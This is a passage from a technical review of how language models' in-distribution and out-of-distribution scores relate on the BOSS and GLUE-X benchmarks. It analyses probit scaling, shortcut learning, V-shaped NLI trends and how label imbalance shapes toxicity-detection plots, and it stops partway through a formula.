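The steep slope for SST-2 comes from a single model, GPT-2. It scores 90.94 on SST-2, just below DistilBERT's 91.17, but its OOD score is 82.46, compared with DistilBERT's 87.06. Without GPT-2, the slope falls to 1.02 and R² rises from 0.72 to 0.85. The fitted line then shows a roughly constant gap of 2 to 3 points between ID and OOD sentiment scores, from the weakest model to the strongest.

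Yang and colleagues also report that discriminative models follow the line more closely than generative ones. They class BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet as discriminative, and BART, T5 and GPT-2, whose pretraining involves producing text, as generative. ELECTRA is in a class that combines both. The average R² is 0.99 for the six discriminative models and 0.92 for the eight generative ones.

But T5-small causes most of the difference between the generative and discriminative fits. Its OOD average, 65.43, is 2.6 points above what the nineteen-model line predicts, the largest deviation of any model. Removing it raises the generative R² to 0.98. A comparison of six models with seven, with R² values of 0.99 and 0.98, is weak evidence for a general rule about how pretraining affects the line. ELECTRA-base is 1.7 points below the line, farther from it than any of the discriminative models, and would weaken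 that group's fit if it were classified as discriminative.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about the slope

The slope of a BOSS line mostly shows what happens as a model learns more from the ID dataset, while the slope of GLUE-X's line shows how finished models with different pretraining and sizes compare.

Both slopes can be right at once. For example, two hypothetical models might each gain 0.6 OOD points per ID point as they train. Model A ends at 80 ID and 60 OOD. Model B had better pretraining, so it scores 3 points higher than A on the OOD data at any given ID score, and it ends at 85 ID and 66 OOD. A plot of the training runs shows slopes of 0.6 and a widening gap between ID and OOD scores, while a plot of only the two finished models shows a slope of 1.2 and a narrowing gap. If real models behave similarly, choosing a better pretrained model narrows the gap, while training the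 same model for longer widens it.

GLUE-X includes the three sizes of T5 that BOSS used for most of its tasks, so the two can be partly compared. T5-small averages 80.35 on the ID data and 65.43 on the OOD data, and T5-large averages 87.70 and 72.81. The gap is 14.9 points for both models, so the slope between them is 1.0. Finished T5 models therefore don't show the widening gap that BOSS reports, but this could be because the datasets also differ.

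The percentage scale also affects the slope because it compresses differences near 100%. GLUE-X's ID scores are closer to 100% than its OOD scores, so a one-point difference in ID score can go with a larger difference in OOD score. The nineteen-model line supports this, since its slope drops from 1.20 on the percentage scale to 0.80 on the probit scale. The table above also supports it, since the slopes below 0.9 belong to RTE and CoLA, the tasks whose ID scores span the widest range and reach the lowest values.

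Between ID scores of 40 and 80, applying the probit to BOSS's NER lines gives slopes of about 0.8 for CoNLL and 0.6 for E-NER and WNUT. BOSS and GLUE-X then no longer point in opposite directions, and GLUE-X's average is similar to BOSS's mildest NER shift. The comparison is rough because F1 scores and averages of mixed metrics aren't accuracies, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the units.

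The remaining difference is probably due to the datasets. BOSS selected hard shifts, which favours slopes below 1, because a model that starts near the diagonal and ends far below it must have followed such a slope. GLUE-X did not select for hard shifts, and nearly every gain on MNLI should carry over to MNLI-mismatched.

Scoring GLUE-X's nineteen models on both sets of OOD data throughout training would directly test whether each model's own line is shallower than the line through the finished models.

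*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) cites GLUE-X for the claim that models with better ID scores are also likely to have better OOD scores, and corrects for this trend when testing whether models that do well on one OOD dataset also do well on another. Without the correction, two OOD scores could rise together merely because some models are better at everything. The study therefore fits a line that predicts each OOD score from the ID score, then correlates the residuals. If the true relationship is curved or changes direction, the residuals still contain some of the effect of ID performance, and two OOD datasets can seem related only because their scores depend on ID performance in a similar nonlinear way.

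## Patterns that bend upward in extractive question answering

Yuan and colleagues classify all three of their question-answering pairs, from SQuAD to AdvQA, NewsQA and SearchQA, as bent (Type II), meaning that F1 on the OOD dataset rises slowly, then faster after a turning point. The bend is sharpest for SearchQA, the OOD dataset on which a fully trained T5 scores lowest (37.47), and mildest for NewsQA, on which it scores highest (63.77). The same model scores 51.19 on AdvQA and 93.14 on SQuAD.

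The steep part of the SearchQA plot, after the turning point, has so much scatter that its slope depends heavily on which models are included. Two versions of T5 that Yuan and colleagues trained with special methods have similar scores on SQuAD (93.51 and 93.32) but differ by about five points on SearchQA (39.57 and 34.51). T5-3B scores higher than the smaller T5 on SQuAD, at 94.38, but lower on SearchQA, at 34.75.

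### Shortcuts first, task knowledge later

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn SQuAD's spurious features first and the task later. For example, if a question begins with "when" and the passage contains only one date, a model can give the right answer without understanding the question. This trick should fail more often on SearchQA, whose passages are more than five times as long as SQuAD's and probably contain more dates. A model that is still learning such tricks would improve on SQuAD but hardly at all on SearchQA. Once it learned to connect the question to the passage, both scores would rise. Passage length can't fully explain the bend, though, because NewsQA's passages are four times as long as SQuAD's and its bend is the mildest.

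The idea comes from a study of two other tasks, natural language inference (MNLI) and paraphrase detection. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on each task and measured its accuracy after every epoch. In-distribution accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on test sets designed to defeat shortcuts, such as HANS, kept rising until about the tenth.

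Tu and colleagues traced the delay to a small number of training examples. In MNLI, a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise usually follows from it, but in 727 of the 393,000 training examples, every word of the hypothesis is in the premise and the label is still not entailment. Accuracy on examples that break the pattern levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for the average example. When the researchers removed enough of these counterexamples from the training data, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect.

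A BERT model with more fine-tuning scored 84.5 on MNLI and 62.5 on HANS, while one from an earlier study with less fine-tuning scored 84.0 and 53.8. A half-point gain in ID accuracy went with a gain of nearly nine points in OOD accuracy, so on an ID-OOD plot the line would turn almost straight up at its right-hand end.

The evidence for late learning is good, but it comes from inference and paraphrase tasks. It also doesn't settle what shape the plot should have, since Yuan and colleagues report V-shapes for inference and explain those by spurious features too. The explanation concerns the order of events within one training run, but the BOSS plots include small models, such as T5-small, that have finished training and so have no later stage in which to learn the task.

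*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) provides more direct evidence. It used two synthetic question-answering datasets that label whether each question can be solved with a shortcut. Models learned the shortcut questions earlier than the others, as the explanation requires. A high proportion of shortcut questions in the training data also made it harder for models to learn to reason later in training. If that holds for SQuAD, the plot might never reach its steep part when the training set contains enough shortcut questions.

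Several experiments could confirm that the order of learning causes the bend:

- Score shortcut questions and other questions separately throughout one training run on SQuAD. Accuracy on the shortcut questions should level off near the turning point, and accuracy on the others should start to climb there.
- Change the share of shortcut questions in the training data and see whether the turning point moves.
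- Compare the turning points of the three pairs. They share the same models and the same SQuAD scores, so if a change inside the model causes the bend, all three plots should turn at roughly the same SQuAD score, unless the datasets need different kinds of knowledge. Yuan and colleagues don't report where the turning points are.

The first two need questions with labelled shortcuts, and few are available for reuse. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) lists the lack of public challenge sets as one of two main concerns about the field.

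### The same bend from the axes alone

A bend can also appear when nothing changes during learning. Take a set of models that lie on one straight line on the probit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%:

probit(OOD) = probit(ID) − 1.5

For an ID accuracy of 80%, the probit is 0.84. Subtracting 1.5 gives −0.66, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of about 26%. Here are the results for five models:

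| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit minus 1.5 | OOD accuracy | OOD points gained per ID point, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.84 | −2.34 | 1 | |
| 50 | 0 | −1.50 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 0.84 | −0.66 | 26 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 1.28 | −0.22 | 41 | 1.6 |
| 95 | 1.64 | 0.14 | 56 | 2.9 |

Two lines fitted to these percentages would show slow growth until around 80, then fast growth. BOSS, which plots raw F1, describes Type II this way.

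The intercept of −1.5 is realistic because T5's final score on AdvQA is 1.46 below its SQuAD score on the probit scale. The difference is 1.13 for NewsQA and 1.81 for SearchQA. If all three lines had a slope of 1, the lower a line was, the more sharply it would bend when plotted in percentages, which matches the order Yuan and colleagues found. The shortcut explanation doesn't predict this order without further assumptions about the datasets.

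Real question-answering models can follow a line like this. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on new questions about Amazon reviews, written in the same way as SQuAD's. A straight line fits the F1 scores with an R² of 0.89 on percentage axes and 0.94 on probit axes. They list seven of the models, with SQuAD scores from 77.2 to 95.1. For six of these, the probit of the Amazon score is 0.56 to 0.59 below the probit of the SQuAD score, so on probit axes they lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 1. The exception is XLNet, the leader on SQuAD. In percentages, the line steepens from about 1.5 Amazon points per SQuAD point in the lower half of the range to about 1.8 in the upper half. The bend is mild because this shift is much milder than those in BOSS.

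For the BOSS datasets themselves, Yuan and colleagues give the scores of T5-3B at three stages: before any fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on five examples, and after fine-tuning on all of SQuAD. Its SQuAD scores are 46.64, 57.67 and 94.38. The slopes between these stages are:

| OOD dataset | Early slope, percentages | Late slope, percentages | Early slope, probit | Late slope, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
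| AdvQA | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| NewsQA | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| SearchQA | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

On percentage axes, the late slope is two to four times the early one. On the probit scale, the bend nearly disappears for AdvQA and shrinks considerably for the other two. All three lines would be straight if the model trained on five examples had scored about 1 point higher on SearchQA and 2 points higher on NewsQA, and a score after so little training could easily be off by that much. Three data points from one model can't rule out a real bend, but they suggest that the percentage axes cause most of this one.

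BOSS's NER plots also use raw F1 but look straight, possibly because they stop at lower scores. A probit line with a slope of about 0.6, roughly that of the harder NER pairs, is nearly straight in percentages between 20 and 80 and then steepens. The NER models reach only about 80 on Few-NERD, while the question-answering models reach 93 on SQuAD. A model that scored 94 on Few-NERD would test this explanation, because the probit line predicts about 62 on WNUT, while extending the straight line in percentages predicts 53.

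### What replotting would settle

With the published BOSS commands, other researchers could redraw the three plots on probit axes. If the points fell on straight lines, there would be no turning point to explain, and the bends would no longer be evidence that models learn shortcuts first, though they still might. If a corner remained at some SQuAD score, the axes could not be the whole cause, and the experiments above would be worth running. The points from training checkpoints should have their own plot, since mixing large and small models can produce a corner on any scale. Researchers would have to leave out models with an F1 of 0, because the probit of 0 is minus infinity.

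Using the probit on F1 is also a problem, because F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. An F1 of 60 could come from a model that answers 60% of the questions perfectly and fails the rest, or from one that gets most answers slightly wrong. These models might respond quite differently to a shift. Exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, is a true accuracy and would be the better score for this test. The choice of score matters, because XLNet's F1 falls by nearly 10 points from SQuAD to the New York Times questions of Miller, Krauth and colleagues, but its exact-match score falls by 40.

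*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with other models. It plots the F1 scores of over 350 models on SQuAD against their scores on 15 other datasets, using the logit scale, which works much like the probit. On average over the 15 datasets, the trend is roughly a straight line. The paper singles out SearchQA as an exception, but not NewsQA. SearchQA's trend lines for fine-tuned models are flatter than those of the other datasets, so a gain on SQuAD brings a smaller gain there. AdvQA is missing because the paper covers only natural shifts.

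One bend remains after the change of scale. On DROP, a dataset whose questions often require arithmetic or counting, Awadalla and colleagues found a two-part trend, in which fine-tuned models improve rapidly once their SQuAD F1 passes about 70. This is the best evidence that real bends occur in question answering, and a model plausibly needs to read fairly well before it can calculate with what it reads. But the two parts of the trend partly correspond to two kinds of model, those fine-tuned on a few examples and those fine-tuned on all of SQuAD. Scoring one model on DROP throughout its training would show whether the bend comes from learning or from plotting the two groups together.

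### Saturation, the opposite pattern

Tu and colleagues found that OOD accuracy keeps rising while ID accuracy levels off, which makes the plot turn steeply upward. This pattern is easy to confuse with saturation, where the OOD score levels off while the ID score keeps rising, so the plot ends flat.

BOSS reports no saturating pair, and neither do the two large studies of SQuAD models. No text benchmark seems to have a well-documented case, although few researchers have looked for one.

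Miller, Krauth and colleagues tested whether researchers, after years of comparing models on the same SQuAD test set, had gradually adapted them to its peculiarities. If so, scores on the old test set would have kept rising while scores on new questions levelled off. The team wrote new questions about Wikipedia articles from the same period. The old and new scores follow a straight line with a slope of 0.92 and an R² of 0.99, with no sign of levelling off.

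In the study by Awadalla and colleagues, the closest thing to saturation occurs when GPT-style models are fine-tuned on more SQuAD examples. Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 1,024 raises the SQuAD score but lowers effective robustness. OOD scores therefore gain less than the general trend predicts, though they may still rise.

BOSS was unlikely to show saturation because its selection favoured OOD datasets on which models did badly. On percentage axes, a straight probit line levels off when the OOD test is much easier than the ID test. With an intercept of +1.5 instead of −1.5, ID accuracies of 10, 20, 50 and 80 would correspond to OOD accuracies of about 59, 75, 93 and 99. Models trained on NaturalQuestions and tested on SQuAD would be a better place to look, since the T5 model trained on NaturalQuestions in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* scored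 higher on SQuAD than on NaturalQuestions.

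## Falling then rising scores in natural language inference

Yuan and colleagues classify all three of their NLI pairs as V-shaped (Type III), meaning that OOD accuracy falls and then rises as in-distribution accuracy increases. The in-distribution dataset is MNLI in each pair, and the OOD datasets are ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI. Plotting accuracy as percentages may cause much of the bend in the question-answering results, but it can't produce a V shape.

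MNLI accuracy runs from about 30% to 90% in all three plots, but the Vs differ greatly in height.

| OOD dataset | OOD accuracy range in the plot | Test examples | 95% sampling error | Finished T5 | Steeper arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | about 28 to 38 | 3,200 | ±1.6 | 36.19 | rising |
| ContractNLI | about 10 to 45 | 2,091 | ±2.0 | 37.06 | falling |
| WANLI | about 20 to 60 | 5,000 | ±1.3 | 63.32 | falling |

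The sampling error is how far a score can easily stray from a model's true accuracy because the test set has only n examples. For a true accuracy p, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table uses p = 1/3, the accuracy of random guessing among three labels.

On ANLI, accuracy falls gently and then rises more steeply, while on ContractNLI and WANLI it falls quickly and then rises slowly. Yuan and colleagues do not publish the slopes or the turning points.

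### The distractor-task explanation

Yuan and colleagues take their explanation from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022). That paper tested Google's PaLM models, with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

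Wei and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains an easier "distractor task" alongside the true one. Small models can do neither, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task and answer that instead, so they score lower than the small ones. Large models can ignore the distractor and do the true task. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the contest's results, illustrates the idea with negated questions. A model that links beagles with dogs but can't handle the "not" will pick "dog" when asked what a beagle is not.

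Yuan and colleagues identify the distractor task in NLI as detecting word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, or other spurious features. A model fine-tuned on MNLI might learn early that a hypothesis sharing most of its words with the premise is usually entailed. This would raise its accuracy on MNLI and lower it on datasets where the rule fails. Later the model would learn to compare what the sentences mean, and both scores would rise.

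The analogy with PaLM is loose. Wei and colleagues varied the size of models that were not fine-tuned on the tasks, whereas the BOSS models learned from labelled MNLI examples and are plotted by their MNLI accuracy. For the explanation to hold in BOSS, the distractor must therefore help on MNLI while hurting on another dataset. The explanation must also fit with Yuan and colleagues' account of question answering, in which learning shortcuts first makes OOD scores rise slowly. The two are compatible if the shortcuts in SQuAD are merely useless on other datasets, while those in MNLI give wrong answers on ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI.

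If the explanation is right, models near the turning point should score below the one-third accuracy expected from guessing, because a useless cue would leave them at that level and only a misleading one could push them lower. Accuracy should fall on the examples where the cue gives the wrong answer and rise on the rest. Scores should also fall less for models that are prevented from using the cue.

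Yuan and colleagues report no experiment that tests any of this. Wei and colleagues call their hypothesis speculative and leave testing it to future work. They also warn that measuring a model's performance on the distractor task would be an imperfect test, because skill at the distractor task can affect performance on the true task in ways other than competing with it.

BOSS contains one rough test of the last prediction. One of the robustness methods Yuan and colleagues tried was a model ensemble designed to avoid known biases in the training data, which should weaken shortcuts such as word overlap. It scored 35.16 on ANLI and 17.79 on ContractNLI, compared with 36.19 and 37.06 for ordinary fine-tuning. This is only slight evidence against the explanation, because the ensemble's MNLI accuracy was also lower (77.67, compared with 89.40 for fine-tuning) and it may have trained badly.

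BOSS lists 17.79% as the ensemble's accuracy on both ContractNLI and WANLI. The WANLI figure is almost certainly a copying error, since WANLI has 5,000 test examples and any accuracy on it must be a multiple of 0.02%. On ContractNLI, 17.79% corresponds to 372 correct answers out of 2,091.

### ANLI: a V around the guessing level

Random guessing scores about 33% on ANLI, and the whole V-shaped trend stays within about five points of that. The lowest models score around 28%, more than three standard errors below guessing, so the trend is not just noise in the test set. The effect is still small, since a model would score 28% if it guessed on 84% of the examples and got the other 16% wrong.

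The rise is also small. By the end of training, T5 scores 36.19%, the same as a model that knew the answer to 4% of the examples and guessed at random on the rest. The models go from slightly below chance to barely above it, while their MNLI accuracy rises from about 30% to about 90%.

The scores below 33% are the most informative. If the three labels are about equally common, as Yuan and colleagues imply by reporting no serious label imbalance in the NLI datasets, a model that guessed or always gave the same answer would score about 33%. Something else must then be lowering the score to 28%.

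Word overlap could explain the fall in scores, but so could the way ANLI was made. People wrote its examples to fool an existing model, so a newly trained model that makes similar errors will do worse than guessing, whatever causes those errors. Splitting ANLI by word overlap would help distinguish these explanations. If overlap is the distractor, accuracy should fall on high-overlap examples where the hypothesis is not entailed and rise on those where it is.

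There is better evidence for the rising side of the V. T5-3B, which is larger than any model in the plots, scored 90.64 on MNLI and 45.97 on ANLI after full fine-tuning. That is 1.2 points more than the smaller T5 on MNLI and 9.8 points more on ANLI. The slope is still about 3.5 on the probit scale, so the steep gain isn't an artifact of the axes. This fits the idea that stronger models get past the distractor, but the gain could also come from a larger pretrained model understanding Wikipedia text better, since most of ANLI's premises come from Wikipedia.

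### ContractNLI: the same answer to everything

Each ContractNLI example pairs a non-disclosure agreement with one of 17 fixed hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." The test set has 123 agreements, which gives 2,091 examples. If a model changes its answer to one hypothesis for every agreement, its accuracy can move by up to 5.9 points, so the ±2.0 in the table above is too small.

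The labels in ContractNLI are also uneven. Koreeda and Manning (2021) report that "entailment" and "not mentioned" (their name for neutral) dominate, and they blame the imbalance for their models' poor results on contradictions. Stanford NLP's web page for the dataset also lists the imbalance among the difficulties of the task. Yuan and colleagues discarded surplus examples to balance the labels in sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, but they left the NLI datasets as they were because they saw no serious imbalance there, which was a mistake in the case of ContractNLI.

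Its effect shows up in the scores of T5-3B at three stages:

| Fine-tuning | MNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.44 | 33.53 | 46.29 | 37.16 |
| Five-shot | 33.19 | 34.94 | 11.24 | 47.60 |
| All of MNLI | 90.64 | 45.97 | 44.57 | 65.16 |

T0-3B, a related model that BOSS tested without fine-tuning, also scored exactly 46.29 on ContractNLI, although its MNLI score was 44.50. That is 968 correct answers out of 2,091 in both cases. Two models that were really reading the contracts would be unlikely to match so exactly, but two models that always gave the same answer would have to. So 46.29% is probably the share of one of the two common labels. (The score appears a third time, for T5-3B with examples in its prompt, but that row repeats the model's other classification scores as well, so it isn't separate evidence.)

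The 11.24 is harder to interpret because it appears only once, but it would fit a model that always answers "contradiction". If both readings are right, the labels make up 46.29%, 42.47% and 11.24% of the test set, which matches Koreeda and Manning's description of two common labels and one rare one. Anyone could check this by counting the public annotations.

With these shares, a model that knows nothing about contracts can get very different scores depending on which answers it prefers:

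| Answers, given without regard to the contract | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 46.3 |
| Each label a third of the time | 33.3 |
| "Contradiction" 60% of the time, the others 20% each | 24.5 |
| Always "contradiction" | 11.2 |

These scores cover almost the whole range of the ContractNLI plot. The falling part of the trend could therefore come from models that start by giving one common answer to everything and then give it less often. This is one way label shift can shape a trend, and the models would not need to learn a misleading cue. T5-3B's ContractNLI accuracy fell by 35 points after five-shot fine-tuning while its MNLI accuracy stayed near a third, so it had learned almost nothing about inference.

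This also makes the left end of the plot unreliable. BOSS includes models from before and early in training, many of which must score near a third on MNLI. Two such models could be 35 points apart on ContractNLI just because they tend to predict different labels. Yuan and colleagues removed outliers by hand, and which points they removed could determine the shape of the curve. The left arm slopes down if the low points are removed, but would slope up if the high points were removed instead.

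A model that has learned a fair amount about MNLI may still give nearly the same answer to every ContractNLI example. The T5 that Yuan and colleagues trained with EDA, which adds altered copies of the training texts, scored 65.57% on MNLI and 46.25% on ContractNLI. The ContractNLI score amounts to 967 correct answers, one fewer than the 968 it would have got by always choosing the most common label.

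Word overlap is a poor explanation for the scores on this dataset. The test contracts average about 1,700 words and the hypotheses about 13, so most words of a hypothesis will appear somewhere in the contract. A model that took overlap as a sign of entailment would answer "entailment" almost every time and score 42% or 46%, near the top of the plot. To score near the bottom, a model would need a cue that points to contradiction, possibly negation, since contracts often contain "shall not".

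Even after their scores rise, T5 and T5-3B finish at 37.06 and 44.57. Both would have done better by ignoring the contract and giving each hypothesis its most common label, which Koreeda and Manning found is right 67.4% of the time. Models that they trained on the contracts reached 87.5%.

The length of the contracts probably contributes to the low scores. Koreeda and Manning report that 86% of them exceed 512 tokens, BERT's maximum input length. T5 models usually have the same limit in practice, so unless BOSS handled long contracts specially, its models never received the relevant clause in many of them.

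### WANLI, and a way to test all three

The evidence for a real V is strongest on WANLI. After training, T5 scores 30 points above guessing, so the rise clearly reflects something the models learned. The lowest score is about 13 points below guessing, a gap much larger than the sampling error. WANLI's GPT-3-generated examples contain difficult patterns found in MNLI, so a cue that works on most of MNLI could plausibly mislead a model on WANLI.

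A preference for one label could still cause some of the fall. T5-3B gained 10 points on WANLI after five-shot fine-tuning while its MNLI accuracy dropped slightly, which suggests that WANLI's labels are uneven too. If one label made up a fifth of the test set, a model that always predicted that label would score 20%.

Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracies on each label, would remove this problem. A model that always gives the same answer gets 100% on one label and 0% on the other two, so its balanced accuracy is 33.3% whatever the label counts are. Answers chosen without regard to the text also score 33.3% on average. If the falling arms disappeared when the plots used balanced accuracy, the Vs on ContractNLI and WANLI would mostly result from label preferences. If the falling arms remained, the models would be learning something misleading, and the next step would be to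 find out whether it was word overlap.

### Finished models on milder shifts

GLUE-X also trains on MNLI, but the scores of its 19 finished models on MNLI-mismatched, SNLI and SICK lie close to a straight line, with no V shape. There are two ways to reconcile this with BOSS.

One possibility is that the shifts are too mild. In BOSS, the fully trained T5 scored only about two points lower on SNLI than on MNLI. For both datasets, workers wrote hypotheses to go with existing sentences, so SNLI probably shares many of MNLI's shortcuts. A shortcut that works on both would raise both scores, so the distractor explanation would predict a rising line.

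The other is that GLUE-X covers only the right-hand end of the curve. Even the weakest model that Yang and colleagues plotted gets about 82% on MNLI. If the turning point is below that, all of their models are on the rising part. A study whose models all score below the turning point would find only a fall, like the inverse trends that Teney and colleagues report for NLI.

Testing the 19 models on ANLI and WANLI would help separate these possibilities. If scores on those datasets rise with MNLI scores, that would suggest the V belongs to weak or partly trained models and matters little when choosing among finished ones. If they fall, the problem is more serious, because the models with the best MNLI scores would be the worst choice for those datasets.

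## Flat and negative patterns in toxicity and paraphrase detection

Of the fifteen BOSS pairs, only Civil Comments to AdvCivil has a trend that falls throughout, and Yuan and colleagues treat it as an outlier that fits none of their three types. Uneven label counts could explain much of the falling part of the trend on ContractNLI. They matter even more here, because a preference for one label is enough to put models on a straight downward line. In paraphrase detection, the GLUE-X paper describes a negative trend that doesn't appear in its scores.

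### AdvCivil and its two falling lines

Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil because they could not find an adversarial test set for toxicity. They took comments from Civil Comments, their ID dataset, and ran an automated attack that inserted typos and distracting sentences, to imitate people who try to get abuse past a filter. An invented example is "You are an idiot" becoming "You are an idoit. The weather was lovely on Sunday." Three annotators removed comments that no longer made sense or no longer matched their label. That left 823 comments, on average 38% longer than those in the Civil Comments test set.

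The plot covers ID accuracies from 10% to 90% and AdvCivil accuracies from 20% to 80%. The points form two separate downward-sloping lines. Yuan and colleagues don't state which models belong to which line.

They suggest that models raise their ID scores partly by learning spurious features. The attack keeps a comment's meaning but destroys those features, so models that rely on them more lose more accuracy on AdvCivil.

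Teney and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple linear model. In a small example of the kind they analyse, a model has to predict a number y, which equals a visible quantity x plus a random part with variance 1. A spurious feature s equals y plus noise, which has variance 1 in the ID data and 9 in the OOD data.

- A model that uses only x has an average squared error of 1 on both datasets.
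- A model trained on the ID data with both x and s learns to predict the midpoint between them. Its error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 on the ID data and (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5 on the OOD data.

Using the spurious feature s halves the ID error and more than doubles the OOD error, but this requires a large change in the noise. If the noise variance were 2 in the OOD data, the OOD error would be 0.75, and s would help on both datasets.

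Shortcuts could explain the pattern, but that explanation doesn't fit the left half of the AdvCivil plot. Toxicity detection has two labels, and the weakest models there get 10% of the Civil Comments test right. A model that scores below 50% can't get its ID score from shortcuts that work on Civil Comments, yet OOD performance already falls as ID performance rises in that range. The attack may also remove useful features. If a typo hides the word "idiot", it removes a valid reason to call the comment toxic.

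### A falling line from label counts alone

Suppose a model ignores the text and answers "toxic" at random for a share r of the comments. Let p be the share of toxic comments in the ID test set and q the share in the OOD test set. The model is right when it answers "toxic" on a toxic comment or "benign" on a benign one, so

ID accuracy = r·p + (1 − r)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + r(2p − 1)

OOD accuracy = r·q + (1 − r)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + r(2q − 1)

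If r goes up by a small amount, ID accuracy changes by 2p − 1 times that amount and OOD accuracy by 2q − 1 times that amount. Changing r therefore moves the model along a straight line with

slope = (2q − 1) / (2p − 1)

At r = ½ both accuracies are 50%, whatever p and q are, so every such line goes through the point (50, 50):

OOD accuracy = 50 + slope × (ID accuracy − 50)

The slope is negative when toxic comments are a minority in one test set and a majority in the other. Every model that ignores the text scores 50% on a balanced test set, so the line is flat if the OOD set is balanced and vertical if the ID set is balanced.

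This gives a competing explanation for the toxicity plots, including the two that Yuan and colleagues call linear. An untrained model may answer "toxic" almost every time, and a few training steps may make it answer "benign" more often before it can tell toxic text from benign text.

### Estimating the toxic shares

The formula needs p and q, which BOSS doesn't list, but they can be estimated from models that give nearly the same answer to every input. Yuan and colleagues tested T0-3B without fine-tuning, and it scored 10.60% on Civil Comments, 80.92% on AdvCivil, 38.48% on Implicit Hate and 44.15% on ToxiGen. If it always answered "toxic", these scores equal the share of toxic examples in each dataset.

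Results from LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, support this reading. With a few labelled examples in its prompt, it scored 89.70%, 20.17%, 63.62% and 59.68% on the same four datasets. If two models always gave opposite answers, their scores would add up to exactly 100% on each dataset. LLaMA's scores and the other model's add up to 100.3%, 101.1%, 102.1% and 103.8%, so LLaMA probably answered "benign" almost every time.

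The error in the Civil Comments estimate is also limited. A model that flags toxic comments at least as often as benign ones can't score below the share of the rarer label, so T0-3B's score means that the rarer label makes up at most 10.6% of the test set. In a collection of public comments, that label is surely "toxic".

The size of the Civil Comments test set also suggests that Yuan and colleagues balanced only their training data. They report balancing the labels in their toxicity data by discarding surplus comments, but their test set has 97,320 comments, exactly as many as the official test split on Hugging Face's *Civil Comments* page. About a tenth of that split is toxic, so balancing it would have removed most of the comments. Their models therefore seem to have been trained on data that was half toxic and tested on data that was about a tenth toxic. Yuan and colleagues used all of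 Implicit Hate as a test set and did no special processing on AdvCivil or ToxiGen.

With label shares estimated from T0-3B, the slopes are −0.78 for AdvCivil, +0.29 for Implicit Hate and +0.15 for ToxiGen. With shares estimated from LLaMA's scores, they are −0.75, +0.34 and +0.24. Only the ToxiGen slope depends much on which model is used. Counting the labels in the four test sets would give the exact shares.

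### How much the formula explains

The next table compares the scores the formula gives, using T0-3B's shares, with the actual scores of T5-3B at three levels of fine-tuning, starting from none, and of the finished T5. The formula columns show what a model that ignores the text would get if it had the same Civil Comments score.

| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil: formula | AdvCivil: actual | Implicit Hate: formula | Implicit Hate: actual | ToxiGen: formula | ToxiGen: actual |
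|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, no fine-tuning | 21.03 | 72.7 | 75.94 | 41.5 | 40.72 | 45.7 | 44.04 |
| T5-3B, five-shot | 66.08 | 37.4 | 43.01 | 54.7 | 57.58 | 52.4 | 54.47 |
| T5-3B, all training data | 86.32 | 21.5 | 60.75 | 60.6 | 63.12 | 55.4 | 70.64 |
| T5, all training data | 87.15 | 20.8 | 57.47 | 60.9 | 63.77 | 55.5 | 68.83 |

In the first two rows, the formula's predictions are all within 6 points of the measured results. Five-shot fine-tuning raised T5-3B's Civil Comments score by 45 points and lowered its AdvCivil score by 33. The formula predicts a 35-point drop on AdvCivil, so shortcuts are needed to explain hardly any of the actual drop.

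For Implicit Hate, the formula also works for finished models. A line from the always-toxic corner of the plot to T5's final score has a slope of 0.33, and the formula gives 0.29 to 0.34. Label counts would produce about the same linear pattern without any task knowledge, although Yuan and colleagues read the pattern as task knowledge carrying over to tweets. The plot therefore can't show that T5 learned anything useful about tweets. It may have, because a model can catch more hateful tweets but wrongly flag more harmless ones and end up with the same accuracy.

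The same kind of line has a slope of 0.32 on ToxiGen, so the formula accounts for between half and three quarters of that slope. The finished T5 scores 13 points above the text-blind prediction, which is good evidence of real transfer.

The formula fits the left half of the AdvCivil plot but not the right. The finished T5 scores 37 points more than a text-blind model would. As T5-3B's ID score rises, its AdvCivil score falls from 75.94 to 43.01 and then rises to 60.75, so it doesn't follow a falling trend. The two falling lines may separate models that have learned little, which lie near the formula's line, from properly trained models, which lie above it. The plot's colours, which show model size and the factor that was varied, could help test this.

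Accuracy also makes some of these results look better than they are. Always answering "benign" would give about 89% accuracy on Civil Comments, the ID dataset, which is 2 points more than T5 gets after training. Always answering "toxic" would beat T5 on AdvCivil by 23 points.

### Why trained models may still trade one score for the other

Label counts can produce a falling trend even among models that read the comments. Let c be the share of toxic comments a model catches and w the share of benign comments it wrongly flags. Then

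accuracy = p·c + (1 − p)(1 − w)

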